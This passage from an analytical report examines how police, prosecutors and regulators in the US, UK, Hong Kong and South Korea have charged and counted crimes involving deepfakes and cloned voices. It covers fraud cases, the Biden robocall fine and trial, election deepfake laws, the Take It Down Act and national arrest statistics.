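A force with no charges from 45 offences may therefore be doing no worse than average. At the average rate, the chance of between zero and four charges is about 94%, so none of those results would be remarkable. The probability of no charges falls below 5% only at about 61 offences. The rule of three, used in reverse, gives a similar figure, since 3 divided by 0.048 is roughly 62. The calculation treats the offences as independent. If one man committed 20 of the 45, a single decision by a prosecutor would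 settle all 20, and a zero would be less surprising.

The 4.8% rate applies to only seven of the 45 AI-related offences that Dorset Police found by keyword, since most of the others involved indecent images of children, which have their own charge rate. At that rate, there is a 71% chance that none of the seven would lead to a charge. Dorset didn't publish any outcomes, and even if it had, seven cases would be too few to show whether the force was neglecting deepfakes.

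A count of zero convictions is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases were reported. Refuge says that its specialist technology team has never supported a survivor whose abuser was convicted of threatening to share an intimate image, although survivors had reported such threats to police. It doesn't give the number of reports. Zero convictions from 20 reports would be unsurprising at ordinary charge rates, but zero from 500 would be strong evidence of a problem.

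### Comparing like with like

The charge rate for sexual deepfakes should be compared with the rate for the same offence committed without AI, in the same police forces and over the same period.

The Home Office's figures on weapons show how to work out an enforcement rate. In the year to March 2026, 13.0% of offences involving a knife led to a charge, compared with 7.5% of the same types of offence without one. That suggests police pursue knife crime harder, but the difference depends on the offence. For assaults the rates were 14.7% with a knife and 8.3% without, while for robberies they were 10.4% and 10.5%.

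The same could happen with AI. If most AI cases in a dataset involve child abuse images and most non-AI cases involve adults, the mix of offences might explain the entire difference in their combined charge rates. The firearms figures also show why definitions matter. Criminal damage with a firearm had a charge rate of 2.3%, against 5.2% without one, probably because about seven in ten of the firearms cases involved a BB gun. Similarly, an AI flag broad enough to include trivial uses of photo filters could hide how police treat serious deepfakes.

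These comparisons need far more cases than any British force has published. If the true charge rate for deepfakes were 2.4%, half the ordinary rate, a researcher would need roughly 500 deepfake offences for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many would probably require pooling several forces' records.

Even the ordinary rate is missing for fraud. The Home Office left fraud out of its July 2026 bulletin because the City of London Police, which supplies the figures, was moving to a new reporting system. Until the Home Office publishes those figures, nobody can say whether AI-enabled frauds in England and Wales lead to a charge less often than other frauds from the same year.

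## Cases over AI-enabled fraud and impersonation

Without official charge rates for AI-enabled fraud, researchers have to compile cases one by one, starting with prosecutions in which the accused used AI to deceive someone.

### Criminal prosecutions

In November 2026 a federal judge in Florida sentenced David Sanchez to 47 months in prison for a fraud that used a cloned voice, according to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Sanchez posed as N3ON, a popular online streamer, to people who were launching a memecoin, a cryptocurrency usually based on a joke or a celebrity's name. He set up accounts that looked like N3ON's, signed agreements in the streamer's name and sent a recording in an AI copy of his voice confirming that he would promote the coin. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency.

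Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Neither offence is specific to AI, and neither is wire fraud, so a search for wire fraud convictions would miss the case. Aggravated identity theft carries a mandatory two years on top of any other sentence, so just over half of the 47-month sentence was for using another person's identity. The court records do describe the cloned voice, along with the fake accounts and signed agreements, but it is hard to say whether the fraud would have failed without the recording.

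Two other American cases show how much the charges can vary. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York announced an indictment accusing Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, of using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. The charges were wire fraud, conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy, and the indictment describes the AI songs at length. In Maryland, police arrested a school athletic director in April 2024 over a fake recording of his principal making racist remarks. Nobody lost money, but the recording badly damaged the principal's reputation. A year later the athletic director accepted a conviction without admitting guilt and received four months in jail. The offence was disrupting school operations, which few researchers would think to search for when looking for deepfake cases.

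The best-known corporate victim is the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. In January 2024, an employee joined a video call on which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling $25 million before anyone noticed the fraud (Lee and Loring, 2026, *Deepfakes-as-a-Service Meets State Laws*). That is nearly 100 times what Sanchez took. No arrest in the Arup case appears to have been made public.

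Hong Kong police have had more success with organised romance scams. In October 2024 they announced 27 arrests over a group that allegedly used deepfakes in video calls with its victims and took about $46 million. Those arrests were on suspicion of conspiracy to defraud, an old common-law offence. A few months later the police announced 31 arrests over a similar operation. Spanish police arrested six people in April 2025 over an investment fraud that used deepfake advertisements and took about €19 million.

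British prosecutions are harder to identify. Prosecutors would normally charge fraud by false representation under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies whether or not the defendant used software to deceive, and police records have no flag for cases involving AI.

| Case | What AI did | Offences |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, sentence in 2026 | Cloned a streamer's voice | Money laundering, aggravated identity theft |
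| New York, indictment in 2024 | Generated songs for bots to stream | Wire fraud, conspiracy, money laundering conspiracy |
| Maryland, conviction in 2025 | Faked a recording of a school principal | Disrupting school operations |
| Hong Kong, 27 arrests in 2024 | Altered faces in video calls | Conspiracy to defraud |

None of these offences mentions AI, so all four are examples of charge substitution. The table lists publicised cases and can't be used as a national total. It also mixes cases at different stages of the legal process. The 58 Hong Kong arrests came from two police operations, and some of the people arrested may never have been charged.

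### The cases beside the complaints

The FBI tagged 22,364 complaints in 2025 as mentioning AI. That is about 11,000 complaints for each of the two federal fraud defendants above, but the ratio mostly reflects how few cases reach the news.

If AI-enabled fraud led to arrests as often as other online crime, 22,364 complaints would produce about 70 arrests at Third Way's rough rate of three per 1,000 reports, or about 220 at the higher rate of about one in 100. A full count would have to be well below 70 to show that American authorities pursue AI-enabled fraud less than other online crime, and nobody has published one. If the true number were 100, there would be no special problem with AI cases, although 99.5% of complaints would still lead to no arrest.

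Even a full count of cases would include some that don't belong in a ratio of cases to complaints. The victims in the New York case were music streaming services and the artists who share their royalty pools, and they probably didn't file consumer complaints. The Maryland principal had no financial loss to report. Only the Florida case closely resembles what people report to the FBI. Court cases also lag behind complaints, so it makes sense to compare complaints from 2025 with arrests in 2025 and 2026, or with sentences in 2027 and later.

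TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* compares sentences and complaints from different periods. It uses the Sentencing Commission's count of 2,590 people sentenced over the eight years ending in 2021 who had used hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, and compares it with the more than one million complaints the FBI received in 2025 alone. A closer comparison uses only 2021, when courts sentenced 482 such people and the FBI received about 847,000 complaints. That is roughly one sentence for every 1,760 complaints, or 0.06%. This comparison is still imprecise because the 482 probably include drug dealers who took payment in cryptocurrency, and the count leaves out people who committed ordinary online fraud without these technologies.

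TechTarget also cites the security company KnowBe4, which found AI-generated elements in about 86% of phishing emails. KnowBe4 sells anti-phishing training, so it has an interest in a high number. But if the figure is even roughly right, AI will soon be involved in nearly every phishing case. For text-based fraud, a count of "AI fraud cases" will then be nearly the same as a count of all fraud cases. Cloned voices and faces will be worth counting separately for longer, because they still indicate a particular kind of deception.

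### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC's rule against impersonating governments and businesses took effect in April 2024. A year later the FTC reported that it had brought five cases under the rule and named four of them: Click Profit, Superior Servicing, Panda Benefit Services and Blackstone Legal. The agency put consumers' 2024 losses to government and business impostors at $2.95 billion.

The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026), which describes its court cases as of 30 June, includes four more:

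| Case | Filed | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Debt Settlement | July 2025 | Debt relief |
| American Tax Service | October 2025 | Tax debt relief |
| Innovative Partners | April 2026 | Health-care products |
| NERD Solutions | April 2026 | Student loan debt relief |

That makes at least nine cases in the rule's first 27 months, or about one every three months. The total may be higher, because the status report leaves out some cases that have ended. Click Profit, for example, is no longer on it.

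The FTC's summaries of the eight named cases don't describe anyone using a cloned voice or a generated face. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, American Tax Service allegedly sent letters that looked like official notices and told recipients that they had been "flagged" for possible tax enforcement. When people phoned in a panic, staff told them that relief programmes were about to close. These tactics don't require AI. Click Profit mentioned AI as a selling point, telling investors that it would help their online shops make money.

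The absence of AI cases is weak evidence of neglect. About 2% of the complaints that the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI. If the same share of impersonation cases involved it, there would be about an 84% chance that none of the eight did. The rule also doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be a grandson, one of the most obvious uses of a cloned voice.

Counting cases by rule has another weakness, because the FTC rarely relies on one law. All four newer cases also allege violations of section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency's telemarketing rule and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law. The FTC could have sued all four defendants without the impersonation rule, although the rule strengthens its claim to civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A search for the rule would also miss the FTC's case against Doxo, a bill payment company. The FTC sued Doxo under other laws in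 April 2024, a few weeks after the rule took effect, for allegedly using misleading search ads to pose as the companies its customers owed.

The FTC can move fast once it files a case. It sued Accelerated Debt Settlement on 14 July 2025 and obtained a temporary restraining order the same day. The three individual defendants accepted permanent injunctions and monetary judgments in March 2026. In the American Tax Service case, the individual defendants settled eight months after the complaint. The status report doesn't show how much any of these defendants have paid.

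The FTC also says it "shut down" 13 websites that impersonated the agency. It wrote to the companies that register web addresses, and they removed the sites at its request. This probably helped consumers as much as a small lawsuit would, but a request isn't a formal order, so a dataset should list the 13 sites separately from the nine cases.

### Platforms and scam advertisements

On 24 September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to update the rule to deal with online platforms. It is concerned about ad optimisation, the software that platforms use to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. A fraudster who pays for advertisements gets the same help from this software as an honest business. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the FTC complained in its notice that platforms profit from this "regardless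 of whether the third parties are legitimate". Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency as writing that tech companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

The FTC didn't propose specific changes to its impersonation rule and left open the possibility of acting in some other way, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026). Comments were due by 30 November, according to PRIA's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*, which also lists related federal notices.

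This is the first step in a slow process. The FTC published the equivalent notice for the original rule in December 2021, and that rule took effect 27 months later. At the same pace, a duty on platforms would take effect around the end of 2028. Until then, a lack of cases against platforms under the impersonation rule isn't an enforcement gap.

The request also changes the target. The FTC's stalled 2024 proposal was aimed at suppliers such as voice-cloning companies. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* explains that it could also have reached payment processors that knowingly handled the proceeds. The new request is about the companies that deliver the fraud to its victims. Platforms may be the better target for deepfake investment advertisements, since they take the fraudster's money and can refuse to run the advertisement. But regulating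 advertisements does nothing to stop phone calls that use a cloned voice.

Schiffrin and Marwick, who surveyed how governments regulate deepfake financial fraud, would probably welcome the general direction. They argue that the rules rely too much on individuals staying alert and should make institutions more responsible. They also blame weak coordination between national authorities, which an American rule for platforms would only partly fix.

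### False claims about AI

Regulators have brought many more cases over exaggerated claims about AI than over the use of AI to deceive people. McDermott Will & Emery's survey, which runs to about the start of 2025, describes 11 actions against companies by the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the Texas attorney general.

| Type of case | Defendants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims about the company's own AI | DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Evolv, IntelliVision, Delphia, Global Predictions, Pieces Technologies | 9 |
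| Supplying an AI tool that could deceive people | Rytr | 1 |
| Deceptive reviews on a platform that happened to use AI | Sitejabber | 1 |

At least nine of the 11 cases are not evidence that regulators were tackling AI-enabled deception. Of the other two, the FTC has since set aside its order against Rytr. Sitejabber, the subject of the other, allegedly collected ratings from customers who hadn't yet received the product and presented them as reviews of it, which doesn't require AI.

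The false claims varied in seriousness. Evolv allegedly overstated how well the scanners it sold to schools and stadiums could detect weapons, which could get somebody killed. IntelliVision claimed its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. Delphia, an investment adviser, claimed to use AI and machine learning that it didn't have, and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two advisers paid a combined $400,000, and DoNotPay paid $193,000.

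These cases continued under the Trump administration. The FTC sued Air AI in 2025 over the marketing of its software and of licences to resell it, and obtained a final order in March 2026. The FTC's status report dates the complaint to 25 September 2025, two weeks after the first injunction on 11 September. The FTC had announced the case on 25 August, so the report probably gives the wrong month for the complaint.

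The same confusion can affect criminal cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that he told investors AI completed the app's purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" among wire fraud cases would return this case alongside the streaming case, which involved heavy use of AI, even though Nate allegedly used almost none.

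### The cloned Biden voice

The best-documented American case over AI impersonation began on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of voters received a robocall in a voice like President Biden's. The call used one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their vote for November. Fortune (2024) reported that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising it. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) reported that he was accused of hiring a magician to make the recording.

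#### The fine

In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed to fine Kramer $6 million, its first proposed fine involving generative AI. The agency had issued its ruling on AI voices less than three weeks after the calls went out, but it based the proposed fine on its rules against spoofing, which means sending a false caller ID. The calls displayed a number that belonged to the household of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The household then received "a stream of pointless callbacks" (quoted in Cooley, 2024).

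AI did affect the size of the fine. The FCC started with $1,000 per call, then doubled it because of the number of calls, Kramer's intent and the use of a deepfake to deceive voters. It applied the $2,000 to 3,000 calls that it had been able to verify:

3,000 × $2,000 = $6,000,000

At the base rate the fine would have been $3 million. The deepfake accounts for part of the other $3 million, though the agency didn't say how much each factor added. In a dataset that recorded only the violation, this would appear as a caller ID case with no connection to AI.

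#### The carrier

Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corporation, which used Life Corporation to send the calls through the phone company Lingo Telecom. Lingo gave the calls the highest level of caller ID attestation, a digital label by which a phone company vouches that the caller may use the number. That made other phone companies less likely to spot the fraud, according to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024). The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million for failing to check its customers properly. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to stricter checks.

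#### The trial

New Hampshire's attorney general brought 26 criminal charges against Kramer, 13 for felony voter suppression and 13 for misdemeanour impersonation of a candidate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot*. Prosecutors based the charges on 13 voters who had received the call, so the number of charges depended on how many recipients they chose to include.

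In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges it considered, the Associated Press reported. His defence had little to do with AI. His lawyers argued that the suppression law didn't apply because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI.

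Juries don't explain their verdicts, but the arguments at trial suggest that the problem lay in the elements of the offences. Before the trial, an official could reasonably have said that existing New Hampshire law already covered a fake presidential robocall. On the four-grade scale for testing such claims, the voter suppression charge was at best arguable. New Hampshire has since made the fraudulent use of deepfakes a separate crime.

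#### The money

The FCC made Kramer's fine final on 26 September 2024. Shepardson of Reuters reported that he had 30 days to pay before the agency would refer the debt to the Justice Department. The FCC can't collect an unpaid fine itself, so the Justice Department has to sue for it in federal court. The government must prove its case again there, and the department's lawyers may have more urgent work.

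After his acquittal, Kramer told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay the FCC's fine. There appears to be no public record of a payment or of a lawsuit to collect the debt. This is typical for the agency. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had ordered robocallers to pay $208.4 million since 2015 and had collected $6,790, or about $3 for every $100,000. Many of those defendants were insolvent, hard to find or abroad. Kramer had appeared in a New Hampshire courtroom, so he was neither hard to find nor abroad.

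| Date | Step | Amount or result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | FCC proposes fines for Kramer and Lingo | $6 million and $2 million |
| May 2024 | New Hampshire charges Kramer | 26 charges |
| August 2024 | Lingo settles | $1 million |
| September 2024 | FCC makes Kramer's fine final | $6 million |
| June 2025 | Jury reaches its verdict | Acquittal on 22 charges |
| By December 2026 | Kramer's payments publicly known | None |

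The FCC proposed $8 million in penalties over the robocall and finally ordered or agreed to $7 million, of which someone agreed to pay $1 million. News stories from 2024 mostly give the larger figures, so a dataset built from headlines will too.

The civic group League of Women Voters and several voters also filed a federal lawsuit against Kramer and the companies involved in the calls. The suit let voters take legal action without depending on the FCC or the attorney general.

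### Election deepfake laws

Prosecutors tried Kramer under laws written without AI in mind, but many states now have laws written for it. Lee and Loring count 46 states with some kind of deepfake law and 169 such laws since 2022, but these totals include laws on sexual images. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that tracks laws on election deepfakes, had counted 28 states with such laws by late 2025. Comparing the number of election cases with the 46-state total would therefore exaggerate the enforcement gap.

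There is little visible enforcement of these laws. No conviction under any of them is widely known, and they did not cover Kramer's case, which involved the country's most famous election deepfake. However, there are several reasons to expect few cases, and only some involve officials who are unwilling to enforce the laws.

State laws on election deepfakes apply for short periods. The Texas law, passed in 2019 and the first of its kind, covers deepfake videos made and distributed within 30 days of an election. In a year with a March primary and a November general election, it applies for about 60 days, plus any before run-offs and local votes. Minnesota's law covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, among other periods, and has heavier penalties for repeat offenders.

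Many laws on political deepfakes let the candidate depicted sue for an order to take the fake down, or require only a label saying that the material is AI-generated. A count of prosecutions would include neither the candidates' lawsuits nor the campaigns that comply by adding a label, so it could be low even if the laws were working well.

A federal judge blocked two California laws from 2024. One restricted deceptive election deepfakes, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment. The other required large platforms to remove or label them, and the judge held that Section 230 overrode it. A court has also struck down Hawaii's law. In 2024, Texas's highest criminal court struck down a provision on misleading claims about who had sent a campaign message. The state's deepfake provision is in the same section of the election code. The court didn't rule on it, but a prosecutor would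 have to expect a similar challenge.

In January 2025 a federal judge denied a request by a state legislator and a political satirist to suspend Minnesota's law, and that April the platform X brought its own challenge. A law that is under challenge but not suspended can still be enforced. However, a county prosecutor who used it would be taking on a constitutional fight over what might be a single misleading video.

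The blocked laws in California and Hawaii are graded "barred", so their lack of cases since the rulings isn't a failure to enforce. For the remaining states, a fair measure would start with an estimate of harm, such as the number of unlabelled deepfakes of candidates that circulated during the periods the laws cover. The November 2026 midterms would have been a good time to collect that data. A researcher would also need to check whether anybody complained, because an election official who never received a complaint had little opportunity to act.

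## Cases over sexual deepfakes of adults

US federal prosecutors have charged at least three people under the main federal law on sexual deepfakes since it took effect in May 2025. South Korean police identified more than 1,400 deepfake suspects in one year. Much of that difference arises because the two countries count different things.

### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Its criminal offences took effect that day, and a year later platforms became required to remove images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

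The crime is to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, or to threaten to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress, lists seven offences, with these maximum prison terms:

| | Real image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing, adult victim | 2 years | 2 years |
| Publishing, victim under 18 | 3 years | 3 years |
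| Threatening, adult victim | 2 years | 18 months |
| Threatening, victim under 18 | 3 years | 30 months |

(Threats involving real images are a single offence with two penalties, which is why seven offences fill eight cells.)

A "digital forgery" is an intimate image created or altered with AI or other technology. When it shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly published it through an online service and that the person shown did not consent. They must also prove that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. Finally, they must prove that the accused intended to cause harm, which can be psychological, or that the publication caused such harm.

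The Act clearly covers posting a deepfake on a public website. Making one and keeping it is not a crime under the Act, and sending it to one person may not be either, because Congress didn't define "publish". A court that followed the dictionary could decide that an email to the victim's boss is not publication, and American courts may read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. One federal court has read "publish" to include direct messages on Twitter, but that case was about a different section of the same statute.

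Constitutional challenges seem less likely to block enforcement. The highest courts of six states have upheld similar laws on sharing intimate images against free-speech challenges, and the federal crime has many of the same limits as those laws.

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry what users post, and to those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC can seek civil penalties for violations. A platform could argue that it has to remove only real images, because the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal provisions also mention "digital forgeries". That argument is rather weak, since the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. No court appears to have ruled on it.

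Neither part of the Act lets a victim sue. A federal law from 2022 lets people sue over the sharing of their intimate images, but it doesn't mention fakes, and whether it covers them is unsettled. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group, says in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that it is lobbying for the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would settle the question.

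### Three federal defendants

By July 2026, Beck, writing for Court Watch, had found three people whom federal prosecutors had charged under the Act. No charges against a fourth person appear to have become public by early December, though some may be sealed or unannounced.

The first defendant was James Strahler of Ohio. Prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against the other two on 20 May 2026, in the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. A 51-year-old man from New Jersey allegedly posted at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women. A 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly posted about 113 albums showing about 50 women, including some who were not public figures. Neither had been convicted at the time, and each faces up to two years in prison. Prosecutors counted only albums from about 19 May 2025 onwards, since they can't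 charge anyone for publishing a deepfake before the Act made it a crime.

Strahler harassed at least six women, which brings the number of adult victims in the three cases to nearly 150. As Beck points out, these are the most prolific or persistent offenders, and it is unclear how much the Act will do about a former boyfriend or a classmate who makes a few images of one person. Such a person is more likely to face local charges, if they are charged at all.

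The federal count excludes local cases. In September 2026, police in Vero Beach, Florida, arrested a 37-year-old man on eight charges, including creating and promoting altered sexual depictions (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Vero Beach man arrested for using AI*). Almost every state had some law on deepfakes before Congress acted, but no agency appears to publish a national total of arrests under these state laws.

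Some federal deepfake cases are missing from the count too. In June 2026 a grand jury in Georgia indicted a New York man for allegedly posting AI-generated nude images of a college student from fake accounts. The Justice Department's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge* (2026) lists only a cyberstalking charge. The alleged harassment ran from January to March 2025, before the Act existed, so prosecutors could not have charged him under it.

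### The Strahler case

The case against Strahler started with local police in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus. A woman came to them after receiving nude pictures of herself from unknown numbers for almost two weeks. Some were real, and others were AI-generated and showed her having sex with various men, including her father. Her mother received them too. Strahler, whom she had dated, posed as a sympathetic friend and offered to keep his phone on so that she could always reach him. Officers said he admitted sending the messages when they questioned him two days after her report.

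On 5 January 2025 he was facing several misdemeanour charges, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). A court ordered him to stay away from the woman, and he was released. In April one of her colleagues began receiving the images, and police brought more misdemeanour charges. A search of his phone led police to two other women he had dated. He had demanded real nude pictures and threatened to send deepfakes to their friends and families if they refused. In June more women came forward, and the police handed the case to the FBI. Prosecutors filed federal charges on 23 June, according to the television channel A&E.

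A federal grand jury indicted him on one count of publishing digital forgeries, two of cyberstalking, and one of producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The last count concerned videos he had made with the faces of boys from his community. He pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Beck dates the plea to 14 July, but the department announced it in April, and the Ohio broadcaster WHIO also gives April. On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

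Headlines described the 15-year sentence as the first under the Take It Down Act. The count under the Act concerned adults, so it carried at most two years, and at least 13 years must come from the cyberstalking and child abuse image charges. A dataset that recorded "15 years" beside the Act would badly mislead readers about the Act's severity. The two Brooklyn defendants can't receive a sentence close to 15 years unless prosecutors add charges.

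Strahler harassed the women from December 2024 to June 2025, and the Act's crime of publishing digital forgeries also existed for only about the last month of that period. Without it, prosecutors could still have charged him with cyberstalking and with offences involving the images of children. The new offence did let them charge him for publishing the deepfakes of adults, and Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes.

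The justice system first responded with local charges. Police identified Strahler within days and charged him twice, but he kept going after each charge.

### Seized websites

Prosecutors have also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 the government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which hosted hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos of famous women. The inquiry began with a tip from Italian police, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. American investigators then passed evidence to France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Because the charges were French, a count of defendants would list him under France.

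Two other operations came later in the year:

| Date | Who seized the sites | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Federal authorities in New Jersey | 2 | Deepfakes of famous women |
| September 2026 | New York District Attorney | 12 | Deepfakes of about 1,200 people |
| October 2026 | Federal authorities in Virginia | 2 | Hacked nude images, some of children |

Alvin Bragg, a local prosecutor, led the September seizure reported in Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). His office took down six times as many deepfake sites as federal authorities are known to have seized under the Act. The October case isn't clearly another use of the Act, because the site sold real images stolen from people's accounts and the Justice Department's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) doesn't mention the Act.

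The first two operations removed 14 deepfake sites. Researchers found 88 such sites in early 2026. If all 14 were among them, authorities have closed about 16% of the 88. The true share could be lower, because the seized sites may not all have been on the researchers' list and new sites may have opened since.

### The FTC and the platforms

Before the removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of it. It also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The letters said that the companies appeared to be breaking the Act by giving victims no way to request removal, and that they risked penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

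Letters that remind or warn a company are not enforcement actions, although the National Center on Sexual Exploitation cited these letters as evidence that the government was enforcing the Act. The FTC wrote in *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it was monitoring compliance and investigating violations, but no lawsuit against a platform under the Act appears to have become public by early December. The public count of enforcement actions over the 48-hour duty is therefore zero after six and a half months.

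The FTC brought five cases in the first year of its impersonation rule. At that pace, it would have brought two or three cases over the removal duty by now. The comparison is rough because the companies in the impersonation cases were also breaking older laws, so the agency may have been investigating some of them before the rule took effect, while a removal case can't start until a platform has missed a deadline that didn't exist before May. If there is still no case by the end of 2027, timing will be a much weaker explanation.

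The warnings to the nudify companies also show a limit of the Act, which requires covered platforms to remove images they host but doesn't ban nudify tools. A company could set up a working removal form and go on producing fake nudes, which its customers would download and post elsewhere.

### Successive offences in England and Wales

Parliament has extended the law on intimate images in England and Wales five times since 2015. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own offences.

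| In force from | Act | What it made a crime |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 | Sharing a private sexual image to cause distress |
| June 2021 | Domestic Abuse Act 2021 | Threatening to share one |
| January 2024 | Online Safety Act 2023 | Sharing or threatening to share an intimate image, real or fake, without having to mean to cause distress |
| February 2026 | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone else to |
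| June 2026 onwards | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Supplying tools for making fake nudes |

The 2015 offence did not cover pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. A man who pasted a colleague's face onto a pornographic photograph and posted it did not commit the offence, although prosecutors could sometimes charge him with harassment. The absence of deepfake cases under that Act was due to this gap in the law, which lasted until 31 January 2024.

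Police and prosecutors have been able to use the sharing offences against deepfakes for nearly three years. But police record real and fake images under the same codes, so Refuge's 4.8% charge rate covers both. Individual cases become known through the courts. In April 2025 a judge at Chelmsford Crown Court jailed an Essex man for five years after he posted deepfakes of women he knew on an online forum. His offences included harassment, so it is hard to tell how much of the sentence was for the deepfakes.

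Any count for the offence of creating a fake must still be tiny, because the Home Office's outcome figures run only to March 2026, less than two months after the offence began on 6 February. A case that police recorded that day and that took the median time for sexual offences, 284 days, would not lead to a charge until mid-November.

The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Ministers often bring parts of a large Act into force on different days, so a researcher should check when each section took effect before counting cases under it.

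The Act's new offence of supplying AI tools targets software designed to strip the clothes from images of real people. Courts can also order a convicted person to delete an intimate image and take down any copy they posted, and disobeying the order is a crime. Another section resembles the American removal duty, giving platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after someone reports it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order platforms to comply. A company executive who ignores such an order without a reasonable excuse could face prison, whereas the American duty is enforced through civil penalties against the company.

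### South Korea's police figures

South Korean police publish the largest numbers of the three countries. They apprehended 963 people over sexual deepfakes in a crackdown from August 2024 to March 2025. Of these, 669 were teenagers, including 72 who were under 14 and therefore too young for criminal punishment.

A second, wider operation against online sexual crime ran from November 2024 to October 2025. It overlapped the first by five months, so the two totals can't be added. Police received 4,413 reports during the second operation, of which 1,553 were for "false video" crimes, the Korean legal category for sexual deepfakes, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* describes the 1,553 as offences that police detected, but they are 35.2% of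 the 4,413 reports, so they must be reported offences, some of which police never solved.

A second figure, 1,827 cases, also includes deepfake material that falls under the laws protecting children and teenagers. Police solved 1,462 of these cases, or 80%, and apprehended 1,438 people. It isn't possible to work out exactly how many victims were adults. The Korea Herald reported that police counted deepfakes of minors in two categories, yet the four main categories add up to exactly the total of 4,413. Either police put each case in only one category, or the total counts some cases twice. The number of cases with adult victims is probably no higher than 1,553.

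The Korea Herald reported that 895 of the deepfake suspects, or 61.8%, were teenagers. (895 out of 1,438 is 62.2%, so police may have used a slightly different total.) Teenagers made up 47.6% of suspects in the operation as a whole. At a forum in Seoul in August 2026, Cho Seung-no, a cybercrime investigator with the city's police, said many young suspects seemed to see the images as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise they were committing a crime.

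From January to July 2026 police counted 419 suspects, or about 60 a month, compared with about 120 a month in the second operation. People may have made fewer deepfakes, or fewer victims may have come forward once news coverage faded, since reports in Korea had risen sharply when the first crackdown began. The 2026 figure may also leave out material showing minors, which would make the actual fall smaller.

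In September 2024, during these operations, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch a sexual deepfake, punishable by up to three years in prison, and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing one to seven years. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the maker of a deepfake intended to distribute it. Some of the people apprehended later may therefore have done things that were legal before the crackdown.

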